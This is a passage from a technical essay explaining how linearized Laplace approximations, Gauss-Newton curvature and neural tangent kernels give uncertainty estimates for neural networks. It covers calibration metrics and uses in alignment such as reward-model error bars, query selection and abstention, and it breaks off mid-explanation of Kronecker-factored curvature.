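# Linearized approximations of large networks as a source of uncertainty estimates for alignment

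## What an uncertainty estimate has to do in alignment work

A neural network computes an output from an input using its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large language model has billions of them. Near the values where training stopped, a much simpler function that is linear in the weights can approximate the network. Statisticians have long had exact formulas for the error bars of linear models, and this approximation lets us apply them to networks. The result is an uncertainty estimate for each output, a number that indicates how far off the output might be.

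AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and much of it relies on networks used in place of human judgment. The usual example is the reward model, which learns from human comparisons to score the quality of responses. Developers then train a language model to produce responses with high scores. The reward model returns a single number whether its training data held thousands of similar responses or none, and that number doesn't show which is the case.

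Uncertainty estimates could show which comparisons are worth a human labeller's time and flag inputs unlike anything in the training data. They could also correct for the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the top-scoring option to be overestimated. Suppose a hundred responses are equally good and the reward model's errors are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of one point. The highest score will then be about 2.5 points too high on average. Training for high scores therefore also favours responses that the reward model overestimates.

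Several open problems in *Learning Theory*, a research agenda the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote for its Alignment Project grant programme, call for a usable measure of uncertainty. One is to find methods that let a system abstain, or decline to answer, on unsafe or low-confidence items while the human overseer still learns as much as possible and the overall regret, meaning the loss compared with the best available behaviour, stays bounded. This is difficult because the items a system abstains on are the hard ones, and they also drop out of its training. A related question is whether "selective" versions of existing oversight methods could work, such as a debate between AI systems that is allowed to leave a question unsettled.

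Other questions in the agenda concern guarantees. Some oversight protocols come with a proof that a property such as honesty holds in all but a small fraction ε of cases, and AISI asks how to keep the error rate at ε after deployment, when the inputs change. A low average error rate is not enough in settings where one error could do large-scale harm. AISI also asks whether, when the data cannot determine the true reward, one could still find lower and upper bounds on it that are tight enough to rule out catastrophic actions.

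### Missing data and chance

Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited training data, and more data would reduce it. A reward model trained only on comparisons of English essays has high epistemic uncertainty about a Welsh poem, and a few hundred comparisons of Welsh poems would remove much of it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome itself. If 55% of annotators prefer the first of two jokes, a model with no information about the next annotator can't predict that person's choice with more than 55% accuracy, however much data it is trained on.

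A common way to separate the two starts from a collection of models that all fit the data. Their total predictive variance splits into two parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average of the models' own variances} + \text{variance of their mean predictions}$$

The first term estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the second, the disagreement, estimates epistemic uncertainty. If every model assigns a probability of 55% for the two jokes, the disagreement is zero, although the outcome is close to a coin flip.

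Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are harder to separate than the formula suggests. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes a case where only two models remain plausible, one certain of "yes" and the other certain of "no". Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between models, but almost nil if it means the number of models still plausible. The paper also cites experiments across many estimation methods in which epistemic and aleatoric scores ranked inputs in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. A score labelled "epistemic" may therefore reflect annotator noise, which is a problem for anyone who uses it to decide where more labels would help.

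Bias causes a different failure. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, trained several networks on a curve with one region that was hard to fit and almost free of noise. The networks fitted that region badly but disagreed little, and their error was counted as aleatoric noise. Linearized methods are vulnerable to the same failure because they centre their error bars on the output of one trained network and cannot detect mistakes that the training procedure makes systematically.

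### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the stated thing happens. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. To measure departures from this they use the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts n predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, with each bin weighted by its size:

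$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For example, a model might give 900 answers at 0.95 confidence, of which 90% are correct, and 100 answers at 0.60 confidence, of which 60% are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its share of the answers, so it is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.045.

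That looks small. But anyone who relied on the 0.95 answers expected 45 errors and got 90.

A model can also easily get a low ECE with confidences that don't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The model above is right 87% of the time. If it attached a confidence of 0.87 to every answer, its ECE would be exactly zero, but the confidences would be useless for finding the 130 wrong answers. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) warns about this case and so reports ECE only alongside other measures.

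One alternative is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true answer. Lower is better, and in expectation only the true probabilities minimize it. NLL therefore penalizes both wrong confidence levels and uninformative ones. If we score only whether each answer was right, the overconfident model has an NLL of 0.378, and the constant confidence of 0.87 has an NLL of 0.386. The overconfident model has the worse ECE but the better NLL because its confidence carries some information about which answers are right.

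AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, given one correct and one incorrect answer drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The constant confidence of 0.87 scores 0.5, and the overconfident model is only slightly better at 0.62.

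AUROC has the opposite weakness, because it depends only on the order of the confidences and not on their size. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) gives an example with three answers, the first two correct and the third wrong, at confidences 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The AUROC is 1, and it stays 1 if the confidences are changed to 0.009 and two values below one billionth in the same order. Real models show a milder form of this problem. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports strong AUROC but high ECE in open language models of 4 to 30 billion parameters, whose confidence tended to fall towards zero or jump to nearly one.

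*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran et al., 2025) found that base models, which are trained only to predict text, are remarkably well calibrated on the meaning of their answers. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning both damage this calibration. Alignment training commonly uses reinforcement learning, so confidence is often no longer reliable in the models where reliability matters most.

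### What each use demands

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the right measure of uncertainty follows from the decision someone has to make and the loss from getting it wrong. The measure is variance under squared-error loss and entropy under logarithmic loss. People making different decisions may therefore properly want different measures, and the same reasoning applies to the four alignment uses of error bars, which require quite different things of an estimate.

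A simple test is to multiply every variance by ten and see what stops working. Scale errors like this are a realistic worry with linearized methods, because a single setting, the prior precision, controls the scale of the error bars. The prior precision expresses how strongly the method assumes that the weights lie near some reference value.

**Query selection** means choosing which inputs to send to human labellers. If the rule is to send the inputs with the largest epistemic variance, only the order matters, so multiplying every variance by ten would select the same batch. A badly miscalibrated estimate can therefore still work well here, provided that it ranks inputs by uncertainty from missing data and not from annotator noise.

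A developer who uses **abstention**, letting a model answer only when its confidence is at least 0.9, for example, needs a reliable estimate of how many of those answers will be wrong. In the worked example, the stated error rate was half the real one. Inflated variances pull confidence towards 0.5, so the model withholds answers it should have given. They can also change how the answers rank by confidence, since confidence depends on both the predicted score and its variance. Refitting the threshold on labelled data corrects the error rate for inputs of the same kind, but it cannot fix a poor ranking. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, about 28% of correct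 answers were still lost, and they found that published values for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85.

**Anomaly flagging** needs an estimate that separates anomalous inputs from ordinary ones at very low false-alarm rates. If 100 of a million daily requests are anomalous, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests produces about 10,000 false alarms a day and at most 100 true ones. AUROC can hide this problem because it averages over every possible false-alarm rate. A detector that finds no anomalies until it has flagged 5% of ordinary inputs, and then finds them all, has an AUROC of 0.95 but catches none of them at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The more useful figure is the share of anomalies caught at a stated low false-alarm rate. Rescaling the variance doesn't affect detection if the variance itself is the score and the developer resets the threshold to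 match.

**A lower bound on a reward** needs a variance estimate of the right size. Suppose a system ranks responses by a cautious score, the predicted reward minus two standard deviations. Response A has a predicted reward of 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and B has 2.2 with 0.2. Their cautious scores are 2.0 and 1.8, so A ranks higher. If both variances are multiplied by ten, the standard deviations grow by a factor of about 3.2, the scores become roughly −0.2 and 0.9, and B ranks higher. Underestimating the variance is more dangerous. With normal errors, the true reward should lie above the bound about 98% of the time, but if the real variance is ten times the estimate, this falls to about 74%. Even with the right variance, the bound covers only errors in learning the objective, not the possibility that the objective was wrong.

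A method that works well for one use may not work for the others. A paper that reports only AUROC has not shown that its method can bound rewards, and one that reports only ECE has not shown that its method can choose queries.

### The two methods to beat

Temperature scaling is an alternative that takes little compute. It divides a model's logits, the raw scores that the final layer turns into probabilities, by a single number T. A T above 1 softens the probabilities and a T below 1 sharpens them. Developers choose T to minimize NLL on held-out labelled data. When Guo and colleagues tried it on a 110-layer image classifier, ECE fell from 16.53% to 1.26%. Accuracy did not change, because dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't affect which answer ranks first. T is also easy to fit, since Mattei and Loureiro show that the problem is convex, with a single best T as long as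 the held-out set contains at least one mistake. If it contains none, which can happen when the set is too small, the fit pushes the model towards complete certainty.

If each of the 1,000 answers above is treated as a two-way choice between right and wrong, a T of 1.34 would turn a confidence of 0.95 into 0.90 and 0.60 into about 0.575. The ECE would drop from 0.045 to 0.0025, but the AUROC would stay at 0.62 because the answers would keep the same order when ranked by confidence. Temperature scaling is limited because it applies the same T to every input, so it cannot widen the error bars for a Welsh poem in particular. Fitting T also assumes that later inputs resemble the held-out ones, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites evidence that calibration gets worse when they do not.

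Deep ensembles are an alternative to linearized approximations that requires more compute. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommended training five copies of a network from different random starting weights, each on the full dataset in a different shuffled order, and averaging their predicted probabilities. In the paper's experiments, results were worse when each copy was trained on its own random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. If the copies disagree on an input, the training data did not determine the answer, so their disagreement serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty for that input. This estimate misses any bias that the copies share, as the curve-fitting experiment by Jiménez and colleagues showed.

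An ensemble of five large language models requires five training runs, storage for five sets of weights, and five computations for every query. A linearized method works from a single trained network, so it could require less compute and storage. To be worth using, it has to provide something that a single fitted temperature cannot, such as a better ranking of inputs by uncertainty, and come close to the quality of an ensemble with a fraction of the compute and storage.

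## How a linear approximation turns a trained network into one with error bars

Training data fix some combinations of a network's weights almost completely and leave others nearly free. If an output depends mostly on the free combinations, another network could fit the data equally well and give a different answer, so the output needs a wide error bar. Linearized methods use the linear approximation to calculate how far the weights could move without making the fit much worse, then convert that range into a variance for each output.

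### From the trained weights to a variance

Let θ be the vector of all the weights, θ* the values where training stopped, and f(x, θ) the network's output for an input x. For simplicity, suppose there is a single output, such as a reward. Linearization replaces it with its first-order Taylor expansion in the weights:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x,\theta) = f(x,\theta^*) + J(x)\,(\theta-\theta^*)$$

The Jacobian J(x) is the row of derivatives of the output with respect to each weight, evaluated at θ* and the input x. The expansion is linear in the weights but remains a complicated function of x, because J(x) can vary with x in complicated ways. At θ = θ*, the expansion equals the network's output exactly, so the method keeps that output and adds an error bar.

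The next step is to find out how uncertain the weights are, which requires a prior, an assumption about the weights before any data. The usual choice is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/δ for each weight, where δ is the prior precision. As Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, explain, ordinary training then already has a probabilistic meaning. Squared-error loss corresponds to Gaussian noise in the data, cross-entropy loss to random class labels, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, to the Gaussian prior. The total training loss is

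$$L(\theta) = -\sum_n \log p(y_n \mid f(x_n,\theta)) + \tfrac{\delta}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

and the posterior is proportional to exp(−L). At a minimum the slope of L is zero, so near θ* the loss is approximately a constant plus ½(θ−θ*)ᵀH(θ−θ*), where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The exponential of minus a quadratic is a Gaussian. The posterior is therefore approximately a Gaussian with mean θ* and covariance H⁻¹. In directions where the loss rises steeply, the data tolerate only small changes to the weights and the variance is small, while in flat directions it is large.

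This is the Laplace approximation, which goes back to a 1774 memoir by Pierre-Simon Laplace. *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (MacKay, 1992) used it to put error bars on the weights and outputs of neural networks. The networks were small enough for MacKay to use the full Hessian.

For a large network the Hessian is a problem. Applying the chain rule twice splits the contribution of each training example into two parts:

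$$-\nabla^2_\theta \log p(y_n\mid f) = J_n^\top \Lambda_n J_n \;-\; r_n\,\nabla^2_\theta f(x_n,\theta)$$

J_n is the Jacobian at training input x_n. Λ_n measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves as the output changes. It is 1/s² for Gaussian noise of variance s², and p(1−p) for a binary label that the network gives probability p. The residual r_n is the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the output, and it is zero if the network fits the example perfectly.

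The generalized Gauss-Newton matrix keeps the Hessian's JᵀΛJ products and drops the term containing the network's second derivatives, which would take far too much computation for a large network. Training also rarely reaches an exact minimum, and away from one the full Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, which would imply negative variances. The Gauss-Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so adding any positive prior precision gives a valid covariance wherever training stopped.

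Khan, Abedi and colleagues (2019), in *Approximate Inference Turns Deep Networks into Gaussian Processes*, note that the dropped term is small enough to ignore when the network fits the training data well, because the residuals are then close to zero. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, object that a perfect fit is unrealistic and would mean overfitting. A reward model should not fit perfectly if its annotators split 55 to 45 between two jokes. Immer and colleagues instead justify dropping the term by linearizing the network. A model that is linear in its weights has no second derivatives with respect to them, so the dropped term is exactly zero for f_lin. The Gauss-Newton matrix, which only approximates the curvature for the original network, is therefore exact for the linearized one.

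With this matrix in place of the Hessian of the data terms, the covariance of the weights is

$$\Sigma = \Bigl(\sum_n J_n^\top\Lambda_n J_n + \delta I\Bigr)^{-1}$$

A linear function of Gaussian variables is also Gaussian, so the output has mean f(x, θ*) and variance

$$v(x) = J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top$$

v(x) estimates epistemic uncertainty. With the weights fixed, each additional training example adds a term to the sum inside the inverse, which can lower v(x) but never raise it. In regression, a new observation has variance v(x) + s², where the noise variance s² is the aleatoric part.

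For both kinds of likelihood above, the labels affect v only through the trained weights. This helps with query selection, because a developer can estimate how much a new label would narrow an error bar before anyone provides it. The drawback is that a training example the network fits badly does not widen the error bars if s² stays the same.

Σ has a row and a column for every weight, so it would have 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights. Large models therefore need approximations to the curvature that take less memory and compute.

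### A network with two weights

Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*, a paper on a Python package for these methods, illustrate the Laplace approximation with a network small enough to work out by hand:

$$f(x) = \theta_2\,\text{ReLU}(\theta_1 x + 1)$$

The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. There are two training examples, with a target of −1 at x = 1 and again at x = −1. The weights θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = −1 fit both perfectly, and the network then outputs −1 for every input. (The prior would pull θ₂ to about −0.95, which we can neglect.)

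At these weights the input to the ReLU is 1, so the network behaves like θ₂(θ₁x + 1). Its derivative is θ₂x with respect to θ₁ and θ₁x + 1 with respect to θ₂, which gives J(x) = (−x, 1). The Jacobians at the two training inputs are (−1, 1) and (1, 1). With a noise variance of 0.1 and a prior precision of 1,

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.1}\left[\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\right]+\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}21&0\\0&21\end{pmatrix}$$

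Each weight therefore has a variance of 1/21, and the output variance is

$$v(x) = \frac{x^2+1}{21}$$

| Input x | Output | Standard deviation | Posterior draws of θ₁ that switch the ReLU off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.22 | none |
| 1 | −1 | 0.31 | fewer than 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.69 | 6% |
| 10 | −1 | 2.19 | 32% |

The output is the same in every row, but the standard deviation is ten times larger at x = 10 than at x = 0. The data come from x = 1 and x = −1, and a small change in θ₁ barely affects the output at those points but has a large effect further out.

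The last column shows where the approximation fails. At x = 3, the ReLU switches off when θ₁ falls below −1/3. The standard deviation of θ₁ is 0.22, so this happens in about 6% of draws from the posterior. The original network then outputs zero, but the linear model has no switch, so its output keeps rising linearly as θ₁ falls.

At x = 3, the linear model's standard deviation is 0.69, close to the 0.67 we get by putting the same posterior draws through the original network. The linear model is much less accurate in the tails. It gives about a 7% chance of a positive output at x = 3, but in the original network this would require a positive θ₂, which is more than four standard deviations away. Someone who used the linear model to bound extreme outputs could be badly misled, even though its standard deviation is almost right.

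### The same error bars from similarities between inputs

We can also calculate v(x) without a covariance matrix for the weights. Define the similarity between two inputs as

$$k(x,x') = \frac{1}{\delta}\,J(x)\,J(x')^\top$$

This function is the kernel of a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the kernel determines how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together. If X stands for all the training inputs, the standard formula for the variance of a Gaussian process at a new input is

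$$v(x) = k(x,x) - k(x,X)\,\bigl[k(X,X)+\Lambda^{-1}\bigr]^{-1}k(X,x)$$

The variance starts at k(x, x), its value before any data, and the training examples reduce it to the extent that they resemble x.

In the two-weight network the kernel is xx′ + 1. At x = 3 the variance before any data is 10. The similarities to the two training inputs are 4 and −2, and each training input has a similarity of 2 to itself and 0 to the other. Adding the noise variance of 0.1 gives 2.1, so

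$$v(3) = 10 - \frac{4^2+(-2)^2}{2.1} = 0.476$$

which is the same as 10/21.

Khan and colleagues proved that this agreement holds in general. The Laplace approximation with a Gauss-Newton matrix is the exact posterior of a linear model with suitably adjusted targets, and that linear model is equivalent to a Gaussian process. When the prior precision is 1, the Gaussian process's kernel is the neural tangent kernel (NTK) at the trained weights.

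Jacot and colleagues had introduced this kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) to describe how networks learn. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) summarizes their central result, which covers feed-forward networks trained by gradient descent for a limited time. As the layers become infinitely wide, the kernel approaches a fixed one that depends only on the number of layers, so the network would behave like a linear model throughout training. The equivalence that Khan and colleagues proved doesn't need infinite width, because it uses the kernel of a finite network after training. It doesn't show whether real networks are close to linear.

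An error bar tends to be wide when the input is unlike the training data. A reward model trained on English essays should have a high variance on a Welsh poem if the poem's Jacobian is unlike any combination of the essays' Jacobians. Two inputs are similar in this sense when their outputs depend on the weights in similar ways, which may not match the similarities a person would notice. If the network processes a strange input much as it processes ordinary ones, the error bar will be narrow.

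The kernel form also changes how much computation is needed, because its largest matrix has a row for each training example instead of each weight. Using only some of the examples shrinks the matrix further. Immer and colleagues did this with 3,200 training images from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.017, compared with 0.066 for the plain network. Their version in terms of weights, which used a simplified covariance, had an ECE of 0.084. They attribute the difference to the simplification. The two forms are mathematically equivalent, but the approximations that make each one practical to compute can lead to quite different error bars.

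### From an uncertain logit to a probability

A classifier outputs a logit, and its error bar is the variance of that logit. For a yes-or-no question, the logistic function σ(a) = 1/(1+e⁻ᵃ) turns the logit into a probability. If the logit is Gaussian with mean μ and variance v, the probability to report is the average of σ over that distribution, which has no closed form.

One solution is to sample a few hundred logits from the Gaussian, apply σ to each and average the results. This takes little compute, because each draw is a single number and the network only has to run once.

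The probit approximation avoids sampling. It uses the similarity in shape between σ(a) and Φ(a√(π/8)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The factor √(π/8) makes the two curves equally steep at zero. The average of Φ over a Gaussian does have an exact formula, and converting back to σ gives

$$p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

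A logit of 2 with no variance gives a probability of 0.88. With a variance of 1, the probability falls to 0.84, and with a variance of 10, it falls to 0.71.

The divisor depends on the input, unlike a single temperature, so the formula can change how answers rank by confidence. An answer with a logit of 1.5 and a variance of 0.5 gets a probability of 0.80, so it now ranks above the answer with a logit of 2 and a variance of 10. Whether this order is better depends on how informative the variances are.

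The formula's divisor is never below 1, so the formula can correct overconfidence but not underconfidence, and it never moves a probability across 0.5. It also merges the two kinds of uncertainty. A logit of 0.9 with no variance gives the same probability, 0.71, as a larger logit with some variance, but more data might resolve only the second case. Anyone choosing questions for human labellers should therefore keep v as well as the final probability.

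With more than two classes, the logits have a covariance matrix, and the same options can be extended to handle it. Daxberger and colleagues compared them on image benchmarks, treating only the final layer's weights as uncertain. They found the probit formula best when weighing performance against computation. Sampling was sometimes better at detecting unfamiliar inputs but took more computation. The Laplace bridge, which turns the Gaussian over logits into a distribution over probability vectors, took as much computation as the probit formula and usually did worse.

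### Why not put sampled weights into the original network?

For years, researchers made predictions from a posterior over the weights without using the linear model. They drew weights from the posterior, ran the original network with each draw, and averaged the predictions. This keeps the ReLU switches that the linear model loses, but the results were often poor because many of the sampled networks no longer fitted the training data.

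Immer and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same posterior for both. Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024) did the same in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*. They used networks with 44,000 weights for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), which have ten classes each, and 270,000 weights for CIFAR-10.

| Experiment | Accuracy, sampled weights | Accuracy, linearized | NLL, sampled weights | NLL, linearized |
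|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immer and colleagues, Fashion-MNIST | 84.4% | 92.3% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Immer and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 21.7% | 81.4% | 2.11 | 0.60 |
| Roy and colleagues, MNIST | 14.6% | 92.6% | 3.81 | 0.31 |
| Roy and colleagues, Fashion-MNIST | 9.8% | 86.2% | 4.51 | 0.42 |
| Roy and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 71.7% | 86.3% | 1.00 | 0.61 |

In two of these experiments, the sampled weights did worse than a uniform guess over the ten classes, which has a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 2.30. Roy and colleagues needed a large prior precision to get meaningful samples on CIFAR-10. This keeps the samples close to the trained weights, but it also shrinks the predictive uncertainty to almost zero.

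Beating sampled weights shows little, however, because the plain CIFAR-10 network of Immer and colleagues, with no error bars, performed almost the same as the linearized version, with an accuracy of 80.9% and an NLL of 0.605. Linearization helped more with unfamiliar inputs. When they used predictive uncertainty to tell CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers, the linearized network had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.79 for the plain network.

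Surprisingly, the second approximation improves on the first. Immer and colleagues attribute this to consistency. The Gauss-Newton matrix is the curvature of the linearized model, so the posterior belongs to that model, and predictions should come from the same model. Roy and colleagues give a geometric explanation of what goes wrong when they don't.

Many settings of the weights produce the same function. In the network w₁·ReLU(w₂x), for example, we can double w₂ and halve w₁ without changing any output. Roy and colleagues call such changes reparameterizations. In a real network the equivalent settings lie along curves, but a Gaussian posterior spreads out along straight lines, so weights drawn from it leave the curve and produce a different function.

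The two-weight network shows this if we delete the training example at x = −1 and keep the expansion at (0, −1). The weights that still give −1 at x = 1 lie on the curve θ₂(θ₁ + 1) = −1. Its tangent at (0, −1) is the direction in which both weights increase by the same amount t. Moving in that direction changes the linearized output at x = 1 by −t + t = 0, so only the prior limits t. With a prior precision of 1, t has a standard deviation of 0.71.

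After such a step, the original network's output at x = 1 is (t − 1)(t + 1) = t² − 1. At t = 0.71 it is −0.5 instead of −1, so the network no longer fits its only training example. If the prior precision is 0.1, one standard deviation is t = 2.24, where the output is 4. The linearized output stays at −1 in both cases.

A network with far more weights than training examples has a huge number of directions in weight space that the data doesn't constrain, and each posterior draw moves along all of them at once. Moving along these directions doesn't change the linearized model's predictions on the training data because, unlike in the original network, the weight settings that give the same predictions there lie along straight lines.

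Two further results from Roy and colleagues support this explanation. When they increased the amount of training data and kept the number of weights fixed, which leaves fewer unconstrained directions, the sampled networks fitted better. They also built a sampler that takes many small steps. At each step it recalculates which directions change the function and moves only along those. With these samples, the original network was 98.7%, 90.6% and 90.5% accurate on the three datasets, higher than the linearized model. The original network can therefore give good predictions if the sampler updates the directions as the weights change. The linearized method corresponds to taking a single step, which requires less computation.

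The unconstrained directions can still account for most of the error bar on a new input. With one training example and a prior precision of 1, the variance at x = 3 is 2.38, of which 2.00 comes from the unconstrained direction. Lowering the prior precision to 0.1 raises the variance to 20.4. With both training examples, the same change raises it only from 0.476 to 0.498. Large networks usually resemble the case with one example, so the scale of their error bars away from the training data depends heavily on the prior precision, which someone has to choose.

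The advantage of linearized predictions also depends on how accurately one represents the curvature. Weber and colleagues fitted a small network to noisy samples of a sine curve and tuned the prior precision and noise level for NLL. With the full curvature matrix, the linearized predictions had an NLL of 0.51 and the sampled ones 3.44. With only the diagonal, the advantage disappeared (2.58 and 2.50, respectively). Roy and colleagues warn that diagonal and block-diagonal approximations break the geometry behind their explanation. If only the final layer's weights are uncertain, the two kinds of prediction coincide, because the network is already linear in those weights. Treating only those weights as uncertain is the default in the library that Daxberger and colleagues released to make Laplace approximations easier to use.

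## Choosing which weights to treat as uncertain

The full covariance matrix for a model with a billion weights would have 10¹⁸ entries and take up four million terabytes at four bytes per entry.

The kernel form needs a smaller matrix. With 100,000 human comparisons as training data, the matrix has 10¹⁰ entries, or 40 gigabytes, which fits on a large server. But the error bar for a new input depends on its similarity to every training example, and the Jacobians of those examples would take up another 400 terabytes.

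Practical methods treat only some weights as uncertain, simplify the covariance matrix, or draw samples from the posterior without computing the matrix. Each shortcut leaves some sources of uncertainty out of the error bar.

### The last layer only

In many networks the final step is a weighted sum. The earlier layers turn the input into a vector of features h(x), and the output is w·h(x), where w holds the weights of the final layer. A last-layer method treats w as uncertain and the features as fixed. The Jacobian with respect to w is simply h(x), so the method needs no differentiation:

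1. Run every training input through the network once and record its features hₙ.
2. Add up Λₙhₙhₙᵀ over the training examples, add the prior precision δ to the diagonal, and invert the result to get Σ.
3. For a new input, compute v(x) = h(x)ᵀ Σ h(x).

Treating only the last layer's weights as uncertain requires a matrix of 16.8 million entries, or 67 megabytes, for a reward model with 4,096 features. The time to build and invert this matrix grows as Nr² + r³ for N training examples and r features, regardless of how many weights the earlier layers have. Each query takes one ordinary run of the network and one small matrix product. Some developers use a method of this kind, the Bayesian linear reward head, to bound learned rewards.

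The method's computing requirements are this low only for models with few outputs. A language model that chooses among 100,000 tokens using 4,096 features has 410 million weights in its last layer alone, and their full covariance matrix would have about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ entries.

The main weakness shows up when we split the Jacobian into the part for the last layer, h(x), and the part for all earlier layers, which we can call E(x). The kernel then splits as well:

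$$k(x,x') = \frac{1}{\delta}\Bigl[h(x)^\top h(x') + E(x)\,E(x')^\top\Bigr]$$

The first term is the last-layer kernel. When x = x′, the second term is a squared length, so it cannot be negative. The prior variance is therefore at least as large when all the weights are treated as uncertain as when only the last layer's are.

The same holds after training if both versions use the same prior precision and noise variance. The posterior variance at x is the smallest expected squared error achievable when predicting the output at x with a linear combination of the training observations. Uncertainty in the earlier layers cannot reduce the error of any such combination, so it cannot reduce the smallest error either.

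In the two-weight network, θ₂ is the last layer and ReLU(θ₁x + 1) is its only feature. At θ₁ = 0 this feature equals 1 for every input. With both training examples, a noise variance of 0.1 and a prior precision of 1, treating only θ₂ as uncertain gives

$$v(x) = \frac{1}{\tfrac{1}{0.1}(1+1)+1} = \frac{1}{21}\quad\text{at every } x$$

With both weights uncertain, the variance is 10/21 at x = 3 and 101/21 at x = 10. The last-layer error bar is right at x = 0 but doesn't widen as x moves away from the data.

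Changing the prior precision doesn't help. The last-layer variance is 1/(20 + δ), which can't exceed 1/20, because the two training examples already determine θ₂ quite well. Multiplying every variance by ten would give the right value at x = 3 but make the variance at x = 0 ten times too large. A reward model could have the same problem if its earlier layers gave a Welsh poem nearly the same features as an English essay.

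### When the last layer is not linear

Last-layer methods can also fail in the opposite direction and add too much variance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, applied one to a network that analyses benchmark results for 12 language models on 29,309 questions. The network estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty and discrimination, which is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Apart from a floor for lucky guesses and a ceiling, the logit of a correct answer is

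$$\text{discrimination}\times(\text{ability}-\text{difficulty})$$

When only ability was treated as uncertain, the expected calibration error (ECE) on held-out answers was about 0.05 to 0.07. When Mandujano Reyes sampled difficulty and discrimination together, ECE rose to between 0.18 and 0.26, and fitting the posterior to ten times as much data did not lower it. Holding discrimination at its trained value and sampling only difficulty reduced ECE to about 0.08.

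According to Mandujano Reyes, this happens because the two uncertain quantities are multiplied together. Suppose that discrimination has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and that ability minus difficulty independently has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. The logit has a variance of 1 if only discrimination varies and 4 if only the difference varies. If both vary, the variance is 9 rather than 5, because the product of the two deviations adds 4. Discrimination is negative in 16% of draws, which would mean that stronger models do worse on the question.

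Sampling weights and linearizing give the same predictions only when the output is linear in the uncertain weights. Both quantities here come from a final linear layer, but they are then multiplied to compute the logit. Linearizing the logit as well would remove the extra 4, although the calibration would still need checking. Developers who add a last-layer method to a model with several outputs should check how the model combines them.

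### Adapter weights with Kronecker-factored curvature

Developers often fine-tune large models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small adapter on top. For a frozen 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W₀ and an adapter of rank 8, the adapted matrix is W₀ + BA, where B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096. The adapter has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in W₀.

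Laplace-LoRA, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats the adapter weights as uncertain and the frozen weights as known. In a model with 64 adapted matrices of this size, the adapters have 4.2 million weights. A full covariance matrix for them would still take about 70 terabytes, so the method also has to simplify the curvature.

The simplification uses the structure of a linear layer. If a matrix receives an input vector a, and g is the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to its output, then the derivative with respect to the matrix itself is gaᵀ. The curvature for that matrix is a sum of Kronecker products, in which every entry of one matrix multiplies the whole of the other. Kronecker-factored curvature replaces the sum of products with a product of sums:

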